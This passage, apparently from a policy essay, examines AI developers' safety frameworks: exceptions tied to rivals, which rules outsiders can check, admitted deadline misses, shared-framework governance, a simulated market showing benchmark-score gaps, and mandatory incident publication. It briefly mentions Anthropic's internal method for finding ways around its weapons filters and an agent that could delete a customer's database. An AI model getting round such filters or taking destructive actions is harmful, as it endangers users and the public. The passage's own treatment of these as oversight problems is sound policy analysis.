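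The companies' exceptions often depend on their rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever others did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a step towards more transparency and accountability. Google may count a model's added risk as low if similar models with few safeguards are already public. Its framework also lets it accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

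These exceptions have a reasonable basis, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the company that benefits from an exception also decides whether it applies. A company that relies on an exception should have to name the rival model and publish the comparison.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*). The phrase "cannot rule out" is useful because it makes uncertainty a reason for caution, whereas a rule that takes effect only after staff confirm the danger gives a company a reason to test less.

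Between those two announcements, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself. When a company changes a rule just as a model approaches the rule's limit, readers need to know which version applied to the decision, even if the company has good reasons for the change.

### Which promises an outsider could find broken

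A rule can be exact and still be impossible for an outsider to check. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes an OpenAI system that must cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. Only someone with access to OpenAI's logs could tell if it took 50. The table sorts several rules by who could discover a breach:

| Rule | Who could find it broken |
|---|---|
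| Anthropic publishes a risk report at least every six months | Anyone, from the dates of the reports |
| OpenAI logs major changes to its governance framework within 30 days | Anyone who knows when the change took effect and accepts that it was major |
| Anthropic discloses each redaction in a public risk report | Someone who has seen the full report, such as an outside reviewer or one of at least 200 employees |
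| OpenAI stops a job's output within 35 seconds | OpenAI's staff, or an auditor with its logs |
| Anthropic gets an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Almost nobody, because Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply |
| Google applies its recommended security or a level that it judges adequate | Nobody, because any level could satisfy the second half |

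A single word can make a rule similarly vague. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use or from staff use to release, and an auditor could check whether that review took place. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so a decision that never reached the group would break no rule.

Developers sometimes break exact rules. In its online version log, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October 2024 to four shortfalls against its first policy. The clearest was that it finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The others involved an ambiguous requirement, weak elicitation in some tests, and a safety margin that one group of tests could not establish. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models much less safe, extended the evaluation deadline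 to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

The longer deadline was defensible, since Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests. But companies prefer vague rules because they prevent admissions like the one Anthropic had to make. If buyers and journalists treat a disclosed three-day delay as a scandal, companies will publish fewer deadlines.

Anthropic also sets itself public goals with target dates. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October. Outsiders can confirm the dates and see that Anthropic did not quietly lower the target, but they have to trust the comparison because Anthropic both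 built the method and graded it. An outside judge could make the result much more convincing by comparing the two sets of findings without knowing where each came from.

### Who maintains a shared framework

A framework used by many firms needs an owner who can settle disputes about its meaning. Firms should not have to accept rulings from a competitor, which is why the proposal for SAFE, an incident exchange, calls for no vendor to be in control. The owner also needs funding, and its funders may expect a say in its decisions.

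Anthropic's log is a good model for handling versions. It gives the date and reason for each change and, for many versions, a marked-up copy showing the changes. It also shows how outsiders can correct errors. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out that a threshold about doubling the rate of progress could refer either to AI's abilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April.

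Frequent changes still make results hard to compare. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists two thresholds, the coverage dates, the redactions and the review process as changed since the previous report. A reader who compares the two reports could mistake a changed threshold for a safer model. As with incident categories, a threshold should get a new name when its meaning changes, and the framework's owner should judge each event by the version in force when it happened.

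Rules on conflicts of interest should name the forbidden ties. Anthropic excludes an outside reviewer if the reviewer's organisation has a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors also may not have such an interest, or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic also says that reviewers should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing Anthropic's board, has had to approve the choice of reviewer. These are good rules, although "entirely" would still allow a reviewer that gets 90% of its income from AI developers.

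A shared framework could borrow most of them. Its owner should publish what each funder pays, cap any one funder's share, and bar people from voting on a rule that determines how their employer's product scores. It should publish corrections even when they embarrass a funder.

Work by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests whether competitors can share such a framework. At a meeting in May 2025, MLCommons asked 34 organisations to imagine deciding whether to launch an agent in 2026 that could place an order or issue a refund, and to list the evaluations they would need. The next month it announced an open standard for agent reliability. The standard was to cover correctness, safety, security and control, and MLCommons promised design principles and benchmarks relevant to business.

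The 23 named contributors include universities, testing companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own agents would be graded under such a standard. The involvement of these five companies makes it more likely that companies will use the standard, but it also gives them a chance to leave out the tests on which their products do badly. The announcement set no delivery dates and contained no rules for funding, voting or corrections. The standard will need these, even though a launch announcement doesn't. It is fair to judge the project by its own question of whether someone about to approve a refund agent can find a current benchmark for each of the four categories and see who paid for it.

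### A simulation of competition over scores

Even a neutral owner can't control what developers do once scores help to sell products. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to study the effects of an evaluator's choices under that pressure. Its experiment compares public tests with private ones, a choice the invented firm also faces.

In the simulation, six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. A regulator, the media and four kinds of funder react to scores and incidents. Each model has an ability level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and use past scores to infer what each benchmark rewards. Decisions for the developers, regulator and funders are made by language models in some runs and by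 fixed rules in others.

In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, a benchmark's score is the sum of a model's abilities, each multiplied by a hidden weight, plus some noise. Customers use published scores to choose a model, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities and their own needs. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best. A gap opens if benchmarks reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need, and if developers learn that working towards the benchmark is the faster way to raise scores. The simulated suite of benchmarks favours reasoning and coding.

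Making all the tests private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in each of the ten runs with language models. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

The cause is a difference in weights. The private versions reward a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones, so the score changes by roughly:

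change in score = Σ ability × (private weight − public weight)

Suppose a model scores 50 in knowledge and 70 in reasoning. A medical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% gives it a score of 57. If the private version weights them at 45% and 55%, the same model scores 61. The model is no more useful to doctors, so a test that already overstated its value now overstates it by 4 more points.

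Dave and colleagues assumed that private tests would have different weights, so the simulation can't show that real ones do. When they kept the public weights and changed only the reporting, the consistent pattern disappeared. In runs with fixed rules, the new weights alone explained 93–96% of the change in the gap, and developers' shifting priorities explained very little. The main result is therefore mostly an arithmetic effect of the new weights. The simulated competition mattered in one respect, because the same calculation with the developers' starting abilities got the direction wrong on three benchmarks.

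Fixed rules and language models agreed on whether 12 of 13 benchmarks were narrowing or widening, but both used the same scoring formula, so their agreement doesn't test the formula. The choice of customers also affected the direction, which reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks when they were measured only against customers who care most about safety.

A simulation like this can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a result, and suggest what to look for in real markets, but it can't show how often the result occurs or how large it would be. Dave and colleagues describe theirs as a source of hypotheses and don't claim to predict any real market. Citing the three widened gaps as a reason to publish test tasks would be a mistake.

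They do suggest an easy precaution. The invented firm can publish what share of its private tasks involves fixing code, handling tool faults, cleaning up files and so on, and have its reviewer confirm the figures. Customers can then compare that mix with their own work.

### Whether publication should be compulsory

The first argument for requiring firms to publish is that they otherwise choose what to reveal. Suppose ten firms have deletion rates of 1 to 10 per 100,000 sessions, and only those at 5 or below publish. Customers see an average of 3 instead of the true average of 5.5.

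Economists reasonably reply that if customers know only the better firms publish, they will assume a silent firm has a rate of about 8, the average for those above 5. Firms at 6 and 7 then gain by publishing, which makes the remaining silent firms look worse, until nearly every firm publishes. But this depends on customers noticing which firms are silent, and on firms using the same definition of a deletion. A firm may also be silent because it has never counted its deletions. Compulsory publication is most useful where those conditions fail, as they do for agents now.

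Free riding is a stronger argument. A firm that publishes its failures helps rivals avoid them and gives their sales staff something to quote. OpenAI makes a similar case about safety measures in general. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its recent pause in training hurt it competitively, while it could not tell whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, likewise sets out principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps. When companies explain in their own safety policies that they can't be careful alone without losing ground to competitors, voluntary publication is unlikely to be enough.

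Opponents answer that a common standard may come too early. A law that had fixed Anthropic's thresholds in February would have been out of date by May. OpenAI proposes basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

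Lawmakers can meet this objection by requiring a firm to publish its own rule, its results and every change, without setting the threshold themselves. California and the EU already require something close to this from the largest developers. OpenAI wrote and published its governance framework to comply, but it still bases its decisions on "holistic judgment". A better law would require firms to answer the questions in the invented firm's table for each rule.

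Small firms can fairly object to the cost, and large firms could exploit it by writing a standard that only a big compliance department can meet. Templates that are free to copy, such as METR's, reduce the cost of writing a policy but not the cost of reading transcripts to find incidents. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Exempting them completely would be a mistake, though, because a small firm's agent can also delete a customer's database. Small firms could be required to publish only an incident count, a denominator and a codebook, with outside review only above a certain number of sessions.

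Requiring publication could also backfire, because a firm that must publish every incident it finds has a reason to look less hard. Lawmakers would have to require firms to publish their detection rate too, measured by the share of planted events they catch.

Regulators should probably require firms to publish the count and its denominator, the detection rate, the codebook version, the decision rule and a log of changes, but let each firm choose its own thresholds. They should first try the format for a year with volunteers of different sizes, because bad wording is much harder to correct in a legal requirement than in a codebook.
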